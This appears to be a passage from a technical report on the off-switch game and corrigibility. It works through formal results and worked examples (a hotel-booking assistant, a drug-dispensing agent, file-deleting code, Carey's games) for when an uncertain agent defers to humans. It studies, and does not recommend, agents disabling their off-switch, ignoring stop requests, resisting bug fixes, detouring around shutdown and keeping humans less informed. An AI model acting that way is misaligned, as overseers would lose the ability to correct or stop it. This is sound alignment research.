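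The second half gives the condition for a strict incentive. Deferring and acting at once lead to different results only when $U$ is negative, and then deferring saves the human a loss. Deferring and switching off lead to different results only when $U$ is positive, and then deferring brings the human a gain. $\Delta$ is the smaller of these two advantages:

$$\Delta = \min\{P(U<0)\,E[-U \mid U<0],\;\; P(U>0)\,E[U \mid U>0]\}$$

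If the robot assigns some probability to both negative and positive values of $U$, both advantages are greater than zero, and so is $\Delta$. Deferring is then the robot's only best move. If the robot rules out either sign, one advantage is zero, and so is $\Delta$.

The robot can be 99% sure that the action is good and still prefer to ask. It also has no reason to switch itself off, since it would then lose the benefit in cases where the human would have approved the action. This partly meets the requirement that an agent should not seek its own shutdown, although the robot has no way to provoke the human into pressing the switch in this game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a version of the assistance game in which the robot can try to block or cause its own shutdown. The human can issue a shutdown command, which works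 as an emergency stop whatever the task.

### Booking a hotel

Russell illustrates the theorem with a robot assistant that has to decide whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through the figures, calling the robot Rob and the user Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth the average, 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. Asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so $\Delta$ is 18 − 10 = 8. The second formula also gives 8, because booking has a 40% chance of being a mistake, and the average mistake would leave Alice worse off by 20.

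Neth also considers a more confident Rob, which puts the value between −10 and 90 and is therefore 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but $\Delta$ has fallen from 8 to 0.5. If the question interrupted Alice in a meeting and left her worse off by 1, the first Rob would still ask, but the more confident one would book at once.

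Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave the robot a bell-shaped distribution over $U$. The incentive grows as the distribution gets wider and shrinks as its average moves away from zero. The robot therefore has the strongest incentive to consult the human when it is most unsure whether acting is better than doing nothing. The theorem guarantees the sign of $\Delta$ but not its size, so a robot can satisfy every condition and still have an incentive too small to outweigh a minor inconvenience.

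### Why information is worth having

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reasoning behind the theorem as exactly analogous to a result about information that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good showed that somebody who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* traces the idea to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and gives a very short proof.

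Suppose an experiment has several possible results, labelled $k$, and the agent can choose between several acts, labelled $j$. Let $g(k,j)$ be the utility of act $j$ when the result is $k$, multiplied by the probability of that result. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, while an agent that decides now has to pick one act for all of them. Therefore

$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\geq\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

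The left side is larger whenever the result might change the agent's decision. If the agent would do the same thing whatever it saw, it gains nothing by looking.

In the off-switch game, the experiment is the human's decision, and the robot's possible acts are to go ahead or do nothing. The two halves of Good's result then match the two halves of Theorem 1. Asking the human never lowers the robot's expected utility, and it raises it if the answer could change what the robot does. For that, the robot must think that the action might be good and might be bad.

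The older theorem has its own conditions. Looking must be free and must leave the agent's options unchanged. Skyrms illustrates the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Costello says he is sure it's dry because he lit it a little while ago to check. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly on what it sees and then choose the best act.

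The analogy is also imperfect, as Neth points out. Somebody who gathers information can still decide to ignore it, whereas a robot that defers has handed over the decision. In the original game this makes no difference, because a robot that knew the human had pressed the switch for a good reason would want to stop anyway. The difference matters once the robot suspects that the human's signal could be wrong.

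### A robot that is certain

Corollary 1 deals with a robot that has no uncertainty left. It gives all its probability to a single value of $U$, so the averages drop out and the incentive is

$$\Delta = \pi(U)U - \max(U,0)$$

If $U$ is positive, this equals $-(1-\pi(U))U$, which is the loss from the human wrongly stopping a good action. If $U$ is negative, it equals $\pi(U)U$, which is the loss from the human wrongly allowing a bad one. Neither can be above zero. Each is zero only if the human makes no mistake, so deferring is among the certain robot's best moves only when the human is perfectly rational. (The formula printed in the paper appears to have the two cases swapped. As printed, $\Delta$ could never be negative, which would contradict the corollary.)

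Even with a perfect human, then, the certain robot neither gains nor loses by deferring. Suppose Rob is sure that the hotel is worth 10 to Alice and thinks there is a 5% chance that she will refuse by accident. Then $\Delta$ is −0.5 and Rob books without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a robot that really knows what the human wants ought to protect them from their own mistakes. But a robot that is certain and wrong will reason in the same way.

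In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved similar results in a model where the robot must learn the utility function from examples. The human sends the robot a list of choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto, and the robot infers the human's tastes from these before deciding whether to defer. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 comparisons from a human who sometimes picked the worse option. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. It had learned as much as the other robots but did not track how unsure it should be. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that nobody should build such systems on models that give no measure of their uncertainty.

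"The Off-Switch Game" also covers the case where communicating with the human loses the robot some utility. Any loss breaks the tie between deferring and not deferring for a robot that is certain what the human wants, so it never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected benefit exceeds the loss, as with the two versions of Rob.

All these results concern a robot that values obedience only as a means to the right outcome, so they don't cover one whose utility function gives weight to obedience itself.

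### The satisfaction agent in the game

The two-drug agent from the previous section fits into the game once we subtract the value of shutdown, 10, from each of its payoffs. After the first protest, the agent is considering giving people stimulants. It gives a probability of 0.75 to stimulants being the right drug, which would be worth +90, and 0.25 to their being the wrong one, which would be worth +30. Acting at once therefore has an expected value of 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 30 = 75.

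The agent believes a rational person would press the switch only if shutdown produced more satisfaction than stimulants. Neither of its candidates allows for that, so it expects that a rational person would never press it. Deferring is therefore also worth 75, and $\Delta$ is 0. The agent is very uncertain, but only about how good the drugs are. The condition for a strict incentive fails because $U$ is never below zero.

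This tie is fragile. The previous section put the chance of somebody reaching for the switch at 1/9 if the agent is giving the right drug and 1/3 if it is giving the wrong one. From the agent's point of view, every such press would be an error that costs 90 or 30. The expected loss is

$$0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \times 90 + 0.25 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 30 = 10$$

so $\Delta$ is −10. Disabling the switch now pays if it costs less than 10, and in the earlier example it cost 5.

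The agent has to interpret every press of the off switch this way, even when people know what they are doing. The more determined they are to turn it off, the less rational they look to the agent, and the more it gains by disabling the switch first.

Now restore the candidate "leave people alone", under which drugging people is worth −110 relative to shutdown. Give it a probability of 10% and let the two drugs share the other 90% in the same proportion as before. Acting at once is worth

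$$0.675 \times 90 + 0.225 \times 30 - 0.1 \times 110 = 56.5$$

A rational human would press the switch if the new candidate were true and would otherwise let the agent continue. Deferring therefore replaces the loss of 110 with zero, so deferring is worth 67.5 and $\Delta$ is 11. The agent leaves the switch working even though it still believes that drugging people is probably right and that acting at once is far better than shutting down.

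The table shows how the incentive changes with the probability of the third candidate, assuming a rational human. All values are relative to shutdown.

| Probability of "leave people alone" | Act at once | Defer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 10% | 56.5 | 67.5 | 11 |
| 20% | 38 | 60 | 22 |
| 50% | −17.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The 20% row shows the previous section's agent between the two protests, when it prefers stimulants to shutdown by 38. On its own, that preference gave it a reason to resist. But it gains another 22 by letting people decide, so it will leave the switch alone if it expects them to decide rationally. In the last row, acting is worse than shutting down, so $\Delta$ measures the advantage of deferring over switching itself off. The agent still prefers to defer because people may want the stimulants after all.

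Theorem 1 and the 2015 example are therefore consistent. Both agents maximise expected utility under uncertainty, but they differ in what they think possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent defers to a rational human if it thinks its plan might be worse than shutdown. Soares and colleagues described an agent whose programmers had left out that possibility.

This leaves a disagreement about how much the theorem achieves. A defender can say that the remedy is easy, since it takes only a small probability on the right kind of candidate, and that careful designers would never rule out the possibility that their machine might do harm. A critic can reply that the designers wanted the off-switch for cases where they had made just this sort of mistake. The game also rules out such mistakes by assumption, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the robot's initial beliefs equal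 to the distribution from which $U$ is drawn, so the robot may not know $U$ but is never wrong about which values are possible.

A tiny probability also helps less here than it did against repeated protests. If the agent gives "leave people alone" a probability of one in a million, $\Delta$ is positive, as the theorem requires, but only about 0.0001. When somebody first reaches for the switch, an incentive that small would not outweigh even a very slight suspicion that they were making a mistake.

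### Costs and limits of the model

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making a machine as uncertain as possible to strengthen its incentive to defer. They imagine a designer who builds a robot for customers whose tastes are known only as a spread across the market. Each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of what an action would be worth to them. The designer could program the robot to treat these indications as noisier than they are, which would keep it unsure and raise $\Delta$. In the paper's calculations, the customers did best when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Beyond that point, extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to defer but made the robot less useful.

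Uncertainty about what the human wants reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, because vetoing a bad proposal doesn't produce a good one. If Rob could choose among a hundred hotels and disregarded everything it knew about Alice's tastes, it would be perfectly safe to leave running, but she would have to keep rejecting its choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that an overconfident robot is difficult to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective, and they infer that it will probably get harder to give machines an incentive to accept oversight as their decisions become more complex.

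"The Off-Switch Game" uses an openly simplified model with one human, one robot and one decision, in which disabling the switch carries no penalty. It leaves repeated decisions and errors in the robot's model of the human for later work.

They note another important limitation, which is that the robot in the game can learn about $U$ only by letting the human decide whether to press the switch. If it could learn some other way, it might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself. For instance, Rob might find Alice's reviews of every hotel she has stayed in, work out from them what she would have answered, and book the room without asking her.

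## When an uncertain agent overrides the human: mistakes, misleading signals and hidden information

Theorem 1 covers a human who never makes a mistake about pressing the switch. If the human can make such mistakes, the robot may expect to do better by bypassing them, even though its only aim is to serve them.

Deferring and acting at once lead to different results only if the human presses the switch, when the robot ends up with 0 instead of $U$. Therefore

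$$\text{value of deferring} - \text{value of acting} = -P(\text{press})\;E[U \mid \text{press}]$$

Here $E[U \mid \text{press}]$ is the average value the robot would put on its action after seeing somebody press the switch. The robot prefers deferring to acting only if this value is negative, meaning the press would convince it that the action was a bad idea. A rational human presses only when $U$ is below zero, so their press is always convincing. A fallible human's press is weaker evidence, so a robot that started out confident might still want to act after seeing it. That robot has a reason to disable the switch beforehand.

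A robot that starts out pessimistic about an action compares deferring to the human with switching itself off. It defers only if the human's approval would convince it that the action was good.

### People who sometimes press the wrong button

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible human as somebody who usually picks the better option but makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The chance that this person allows an action of value $U$ is

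$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\tau}}$$

where τ measures how error-prone the person is. (The paper calls it β, but β stood for reliability earlier in this report, and τ is 1 divided by that β.) When τ is close to zero the person is rational, and when τ is very large they might as well toss a coin. The person who lunged for the switch in the drug example had a τ of about 43.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot's beliefs about $U$ form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. So μ is what the robot expects the action to be worth, and σ is how unsure it is. Theorem 2 then gives the incentive to defer:

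$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

$C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, by stopping an action that the robot expected to be good or allowing one that it expected to be bad. If the human did this at random, the robot would expect to lose $|\mu|\Pr(C)$. The other term is the benefit the robot gets because the human's decisions depend on how good the action is. $\pi'(U)$ is the slope of π, which is how fast the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and $E[\pi'(U)]$ is its average over the robot's beliefs. A steep slope means the human's answer depends closely on the action's value. The term multiplies this average by σ², the variance of the robot's beliefs, because such an answer is more useful to a robot that is less sure of the action's value.

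The proof uses a standard fact about bell curves, that $E[U\pi(U)] = \mu E[\pi(U)] + \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)]$. The left side is the value of deferring. If μ is positive, the alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves $\sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - \mu(1 - E[\pi(U)])$, where $1 - E[\pi(U)]$ is the chance that the human presses the switch. If μ is negative, the alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. In that case, $E[\pi(U)]$ is the chance that the human overrules the robot by letting it go ahead.

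Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. In their view, nobody should give the toddler a prominent button that stops the car. The car has little uncertainty about its goal, which is to drive safely to school, so σ is small. If something were wrong with its driving, a toddler would struggle to understand the problem, let alone respond sensibly, so τ is large. Together, these make Δ negative. They add that the argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning and wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

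Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found a simpler way to state the condition. With the same bell curve and the same kind of noise, the robot is willing to defer exactly when

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}$$

Doubling the robot's standard deviation therefore quadruples the highest noise level, τ, at which it will still ask the human, and doubling its expected gain from the action halves that limit. Suppose Rob, the hotel-booking assistant, has a standard deviation of 20. If it expects the hotel to be worth 10 to Alice, it asks her as long as τ is at most 20. An Alice with a τ of 20 would refuse a hotel worth 20 to her 27% of the time. If Rob expects the hotel to be worth 40, τ can be at most 5, and an Alice with a τ of 5 would refuse the same hotel only about 2% of the time.

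Agrawal and colleagues looked for this result with several robots and show that robots which would each defer alone may not defer together. If the value of two actions taken together is the sum of their separate values, robots that defer individually also defer as a group. In several cases where the values combine differently, this does not hold. The failure fits the condition above, because one robot's expected gain from acting can depend on what the other does, and that can push the gain past the threshold.

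### Counting false alarms and missed harms

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) set out to do without the convenient assumptions of bell curves and this particular kind of noise. They treat a fallible human as rational with some probability and otherwise "anti-rational", meaning that the human chooses whatever is worse for them. With only two options, every mistake is a choice of the worse one, so this assumption is harmless here, although Benavoli and colleagues call it counterintuitive.

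The robot needs five numbers. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is good, $G$ its average value if it is good, and $L$ the average loss if it is bad. Let $r_G$ be the chance that the human decides correctly when the action is good, and $r_L$ the chance that they decide correctly when it is bad. If the robot defers, the action goes ahead when it is good and the human rightly allows it, or when it is bad and the human wrongly allows it. Deferring is therefore worth

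$$p\,r_G\,G - (1-p)(1-r_L)\,L$$

Acting at once is worth $pG - (1-p)L$. Subtracting this gives the advantage of deferring over acting:

$$(1-p)\,r_L\,L - p\,(1-r_G)\,G$$

This is the harm that the human prevents minus the good that the human blocks. (Wängberg and colleagues' main theorem, as printed, has $r_L$ where it should have $1-r_L$, although their proof has it right. A corollary also loses a term, so that its condition for acting could never hold.)

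Of the two kinds of mistake, only false alarms give the robot a reason to disable its switch. Somebody who approves everything without looking prevents no harm but blocks nothing good, so the advantage of deferring to them is zero and the robot has no reason to bypass them. Somebody who panics and stops everything gives the robot a reason to bypass them whenever the action looks good on balance.

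Wängberg and colleagues' formula is exact only if the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how good or bad the action is, though they present their result as covering any pattern of human error. The noisy human above breaks this condition, since they make most of their mistakes when little is at stake.

### A robot that is 90% sure

Neth applies the same reasoning to the more confident Rob. This Rob estimates that the hotel's value is between −10 and 90, and it gains only 0.5 by asking Alice if she always answers correctly.

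Now suppose that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, whether or not she wants the hotel. In the formula, $p$ is 0.9, $G$ is 45, $L$ is 5, and $r_G$ and $r_L$ are both $1-\varepsilon$. Asking is worth

$$0.9(1-\varepsilon) \times 45 - 0.1\,\varepsilon \times 5 = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

This falls below 40, the value of booking at once, when ε is more than about 1.2%. Beyond that point, Rob books without asking.

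The earlier, less confident Rob put the value between −40 and 60. For him, asking is worth $18 - 26\varepsilon$ and booking is worth 10, so he keeps asking unless Alice misleads him more than about 31% of the time. Neth points out that this threshold can be as low as we like if Rob is confident enough. If Rob put the value between −1 and 99, he would stop asking if Alice misled him more than about 0.01% of the time.

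Alice's answer can mislead Rob because the line is bad and a "yes" sounds like a "no", because she is lying, or because she has deceived herself about what she wants. Strategic lying is the least likely of these if Rob shares Alice's goal. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an honest message is always the best one to send when the sender's only failing is that they can't tell apart options of nearly equal value. Alice might still lie if she doesn't trust Rob, and honesty doesn't help with a bad line or self-deception.

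Designers could try to build Rob so that it ignores the possibility of a misleading answer. Neth doubts this would work, because an AI system needs an accurate model of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. A system that never expects people to mislead it would be too bad at those tasks for anyone to use it in important roles.

### Listening without obeying

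Neth's Rob meets all the conditions of Good's theorem, yet it prefers not to defer, because deferring would prevent it from booking the hotel after Alice refuses.

Suppose ε is 2%. Deferring is then worth 39.68, slightly less than booking at once. Hearing Alice's answer while remaining free to ignore it is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book either way. If she refuses, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{Alice wants it} \mid \text{she refuses}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 0.155$$

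Rob is now about 84% sure that Alice doesn't want the hotel. But a hotel she wants is worth 45 on average and one she doesn't want loses only 5, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8. Rob therefore books the room despite believing that Alice probably meant her refusal.

How much this matters in practice depends on what the switch does. If it cuts the power, Rob has to disable it in advance to keep running. If it only sends Rob a request to stop, Rob can leave the switch alone and ignore the request, which Neth says is no better.

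Neth also argues that some agents don't value information. Good's theorem applies to expected utility maximisers, and designers might prefer an AI system that pays extra attention to the worst case, as many people do. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of this kind, in which an agent can rationally turn down free information because it might be misleading.

A simple version starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by the square of its probability. Suppose, to take illustrative numbers, that Rob thinks there is a 10% chance that a hotel is worth 50 to Alice and a 90% chance that it is worth −10, and that her answer is wrong 10% of the time. If she says yes, the two possibilities become equally likely. Booking then scores $-10 + 0.5^2 \times 60 = 5$, so Rob would book. Before asking, it foresees a 9% chance of a mistaken yes,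 a 9% chance of a correct one, and an 82% chance of a no. Asking therefore scores

$$-10 + 0.91^2 \times 10 + 0.09^2 \times 50 \approx -1.3$$

Doing nothing scores 0, so Rob doesn't ask. An expected utility maximiser would value asking at $0.09 \times 50 - 0.09 \times 10 = 3.6$ and would ask. Here Rob's reluctance leads it to do nothing, which is harmless, but Rob is no longer guaranteed to consult Alice.

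An agent may also have reason to doubt that it will update correctly, whereas Good's theorem assumes it has no such doubt. Exact updating by Bayes' rule takes too much computation in complicated cases, so real machines will approximate it. A sufficiently advanced machine would also realise that it is a physical object whose updating could go wrong. Neth has shown elsewhere that giving any probability to such a failure can make it rational to refuse free information in some situations. It is unclear how often real systems would meet those situations, and Neth accepts that nobody knows much about what advanced AI agents will be like, but the guarantee of deference still depends on assumptions that may not hold.

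### The drug agent's threshold

The agent that gives people stimulants now deals with people who can make mistakes. As before, it assigns a 10% probability to the candidate "leave people alone", and all values are relative to shutdown. Acting at once is worth 56.5, while deferring would be worth 67.5 if people never made mistakes.

Suppose the agent thinks that people decide wrongly with probability ε, whichever candidate is true. Then in the 90% of cases where people want the drugs, it expects to lose a fraction ε of the 67.5. In the other 10%, people fail to stop it with probability ε, which loses 110. Deferring is worth

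$$67.5(1-\varepsilon) - 0.1\,\varepsilon \times 110 = 67.5 - 78.5\,\varepsilon$$

This is less than 56.5 when ε is more than 11/78.5, or about 14%. An agent that thinks people get this decision wrong more than one time in seven will therefore override them.

This threshold follows from the original example, where the agent preferred shutdown once its probability for "leave people alone" rose above 40.5%. If the error rate ε is 14%, a press of the switch raises that probability from 10% to about 40.5%. With a lower error rate, the agent would prefer to stop after a press, so it is willing to let people use the switch, but with a higher one it would still prefer to carry on.

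The amount of error that the agent will tolerate depends heavily on where it started:

| Initial probability of "leave people alone" | Act at once | Defer to people who never err | Error rate above which the agent overrides people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.15 | 74.25 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 65.75 | 71.25 | 7.2% |
| 10% | 56.5 | 67.5 | 14.0% |
| 20% | 38 | 60 | 26.8% |

An agent that started with a probability of one in a million would override anyone it expected to err more than about 1.5 times in a million.

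The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Take the noisy person with a τ of about 43, who wrongly stops the right drug one time in nine and the wrong drug one time in three. If this person wants to be left alone, they fail to press the switch only about 7% of the time, because so much is at stake. Overall the agent expects a wrong decision nearly 16% of the time, which is above the threshold of 14%. Yet deferring to this person is worth

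$$0.675 \times \tfrac{8}{9} \times 90 + 0.225 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 30 - 0.1 \times 0.073 \times 110 \approx 57.7$$

This is slightly more than 56.5, so the agent defers. With this person's average error rates, the five-number formula would give about 55.4, which wrongly implies that the agent overrides them. People who mostly make mistakes about small things keep more control than their overall error rate suggests.

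In all these calculations, ε is the agent's estimate of how often people are wrong. An agent that believes they are wrong 15% of the time will still override people who do want to be left alone and press the switch correctly every time.

### When the machine knows something the human does not

In the cases so far, the human has known what the action is worth to them. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The human is still perfectly rational, asking carries no penalty and both players want the same thing, but each may know something that the other doesn't.

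Their main example is about deleting files. A human asks an AI assistant to delete some files from a computer that runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. The human knows which version it is and the assistant doesn't. The assistant obtains some code for the job, which is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

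| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, but legacy code on the newer system only fails to delete the files. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. A human with version 1.0 can expect an average of −1 from running the code and refuses, while a human with version 2.0 can expect an average of +2 and agrees. The expected payoff is $(0 + 0 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1$.

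The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. It then gets +3 or −1 with legacy code, 0 when a human with version 1.0 refuses modern code, and +5 when a human with version 2.0 accepts it. Its expected payoff is $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4$, which is higher than any other pair of strategies achieves.

When the code is legacy, an assistant that waited for the human's decision would get the wrong one in both cases. The human with version 1.0 refuses because of the danger from modern code, and so blocks legacy code that would have worked. The human with version 2.0 agrees, and the code fails. Both humans reason correctly from what they know. The assistant overrides them because it can infer from a refusal that the computer runs version 1.0, on which legacy code is worth running.

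Garber and colleagues also prove two results for the extreme cases. If the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without losing anything, as in the original game. If the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to defer. Both results hold even when neither the human nor the assistant knows the whole situation.

It would be natural to conclude that telling the human more must make the assistant defer more. Garber and colleagues show that this is false with a variant that has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

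| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human can see only the first digit of the version number. They refuse if the version is 1.0 or 1.1 and agree if it is 2.0. The assistant does best by always waiting, and the result is worth 1 on average. If the human can see the full number, they refuse only version 1.0. The assistant then does best by running type A code without asking and waiting only with type B, and the average rises to 4/3.

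The better-informed human makes better decisions about type B code, because they can now accept it on version 1.1. But they make worse decisions about type A code. They still block it on version 1.0, where it would have helped, and now they also accept it on version 1.1, where it does harm. The assistant can see that the code is type A, so it stops asking the human about it.

Communication doesn't reliably solve the problem either. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer. But if it can send only a limited number of messages, allowing it one more can change its best policy from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. If the human doesn't consider what the assistant's decision to wait might reveal, giving the human more information can lower the payoff for both of them, so the assistant could have an incentive to keep the human less informed.

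These policies are by definition the best ones for the human, but Garber and colleagues argue that people may still want to stop a machine that follows them, because the payoffs in a model may not capture everything people care about. The paper leaves open whether games like these come up often in practice. Its examples show that a rational human and a shared goal are not enough to guarantee that a machine will defer when it has information of its own.

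### The price of asking

Asking also takes up people's time, which lowers the error rate a robot will tolerate. If each consultation made people worse off by 5, the drug agent's threshold would fall from 14% to below 8%.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, point out that people find it hard to judge a long, complicated plan, so a robot has good reason to doubt their verdict on one. Splitting the plan into small steps makes each verdict more trustworthy but means asking more questions, so a robot that weighs both effects will skip some of them. Gleave, commenting on the post, would rather have an assistant like this than one that seeks approval for everything, as long as it is no more confident than its evidence justifies. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to keep a working off-switch shouldn't treat communication with the robot as a burden.

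### Whether being overruled is bad for people

A robot that overrides a mistaken human may benefit them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues this using a model where a human gives a robot a series of orders and the robot decides whether to follow each one. In the paper's example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

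The robot in Milli and colleagues' model treats each order as evidence of what the human wants, combines it with all the earlier orders, and does whatever looks best on average. They prove that this robot can expect to do at least as well as one that always obeys. It does strictly better if the human sometimes gives the wrong order, because the pattern across many orders can reveal a mistake in one. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational.

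Milli and colleagues also ran simulations in which the robot chose among ten actions. As the robot learned more, it obeyed less, until it followed only orders that were right anyway. The more mistakes the human made, the more they eventually gained from a robot that could disobey, though the robot also took longer to learn what they wanted. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, since a robot that must always obey can never do better than the person giving the orders.

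This is a good answer to the worry about Rob and Alice if Rob has sensible beliefs about her. If she really would like nine out of ten such hotels and gives a misleading answer 2% of the time, booking without asking leaves her better off on average, and she might choose that policy herself. The argument also works best when mistakes are easy to undo, as with a hotel booking that Alice can cancel.

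Milli and colleagues don't recommend disobedience for today's robots. Their proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the human, and they think real models of human preferences will almost certainly be wrong in some way. For example, the robot is likely to misjudge how often the human makes mistakes. One of their suggestions is that the robot ignore its prior and act on the single set of preferences that best explains the orders it has received. This isn't the best policy in theory, but in their model the robot takes the same actions even if it is wrong about the human's error rate. It is also at least as willing to obey the human's first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of the human's preferences. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that until then designers should make them "err on the side of obedience".

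Neth accepts that Rob is, in a sense, acting rationally when it doesn't defer. Its decision also looks acceptable from the outside if its prior is reasonable, but can look terrible if its prior is strange. Neth adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob is confident enough that people would approve, and suspects that their answer might mislead it, it will go ahead without asking. Even if a robot defers in almost every case, a single exception like this could be irreversible.

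If people can make mistakes, whether the machine defers to them depends on its prior over human preferences. In the running example, an agent that thinks people err 15% of the time overrides them if it starts with a 10% probability on "leave people alone", and defers if it starts with 20%. The programmers would have to choose that starting probability before switching it on. Designers hoped that uncertainty would spare them from writing down a perfect goal, but Neth sees no reason to think that a correct prior is any easier to write down.

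## When the rule for learning the goal is wrong

A learning rule can be wrong because its prior is bad, because the list of candidate goals leaves something out, or because the programmers made a mistake about how observations count for or against each candidate. All such errors are called misspecification, and they can make an agent resist shutdown even when the person at the switch makes no mistakes.

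### Three things the drug agent can be unsure about

| What the doubt is about | In the drug case | What can settle it for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world | Which drug makes people more content? | Trials and brain scans |
| The goal, within a given list of candidates | Should the agent aim for contentment, for elation, or for leaving people alone? | What people say and do, as the learning rule interprets it |
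| The learning rule itself | Is the list complete, are the starting probabilities sensible, and does a protest mean what the rule takes it to mean? | Nothing, because the agent has no other standard for judging goals |

Utility uncertainty covers the first two rows. Soares and colleagues used the drug example to show that it does not cover the last row, where programmers most need to be able to correct "mistakes in their formulation of how to determine the 'correct' behavior".

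An error like this can do damage even when the right goal is on the list with a reasonable prior. The agent in the earlier example gave "leave people alone" a 10% probability and shut itself down after two protests. Under its rule, people who want to be left alone protest 90% of the time. Suppose a programmer types 10% instead. After a protest against opiates, the probability of "leave people alone" falls from 10% to 2.7%, and after a protest against stimulants it falls to 0.9%, so each protest makes the agent more confident that people want drugs.

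The programmers notice the typing error and try to fix it. With the correct figure, the agent would shut down at once, which is worth 10. Under its current probabilities, each drug is worth about 68, so the agent expects to lose 58 if the error is fixed and has a reason to prevent the repair. If the rule treats an attempt to reach the off-switch as another protest, the attempt gives the agent even more reason to prevent the repair.

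### Carey's games

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, made the same point with a series of small games in which a human gives orders and a machine decides whether to follow them. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action whose value depends on a number θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, while the machine correctly believes that each is equally likely.

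The true value of the risky action is 2 − 52θ. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong and gave the machine 2 + 52θ instead, and the machine doesn't know this error is possible.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true worth | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, according to a faulty machine | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Shutdown, where available | 0 | 0 |

In the opening game, the human can't shut the machine down. A faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human orders, since even a payoff of 2 is better than 1. In 10% × 50% = 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9. Even with the best possible orders, the human averages −1.05 and would do better not to switch the machine on.

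Carey adds a shutdown option: the human can order the machine to stop after it has started on the risky course but before it does any harm. The machine treats the order as evidence about θ. But it calculates that continuing is worth either 2 or 54 and stopping is worth 0, so no value of θ would make the order sensible. It concludes that the human has made a mistake and continues, so the average is still −1.05.

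Next, the programmers hard-code an override, so that the machine shuts down on command whatever it believes. The human can order the safe action and then order shutdown if the machine sets out on the risky course anyway. A working machine obeys the first order and produces 1, while a faulty one ends up switched off and produces 0. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. (Carey offers this as one winning strategy. A human who ordered the risky action whenever θ was 0 would average 1.45.)

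The override works only in the state where the human can give the shutdown order. In the following game, the machine can take a detour around that state and still reach the risky action's payoff. A faulty machine expects the risky action to be worth 28, the average of 2 and 54. People occasionally give the wrong order, and if the machine expects a mistaken shutdown order one time in a thousand, going through the state with the button lowers its expected payoff by 0.028. The detour doesn't lower it at all, so the machine takes the detour, and the human's average payoff falls back to −1.05.

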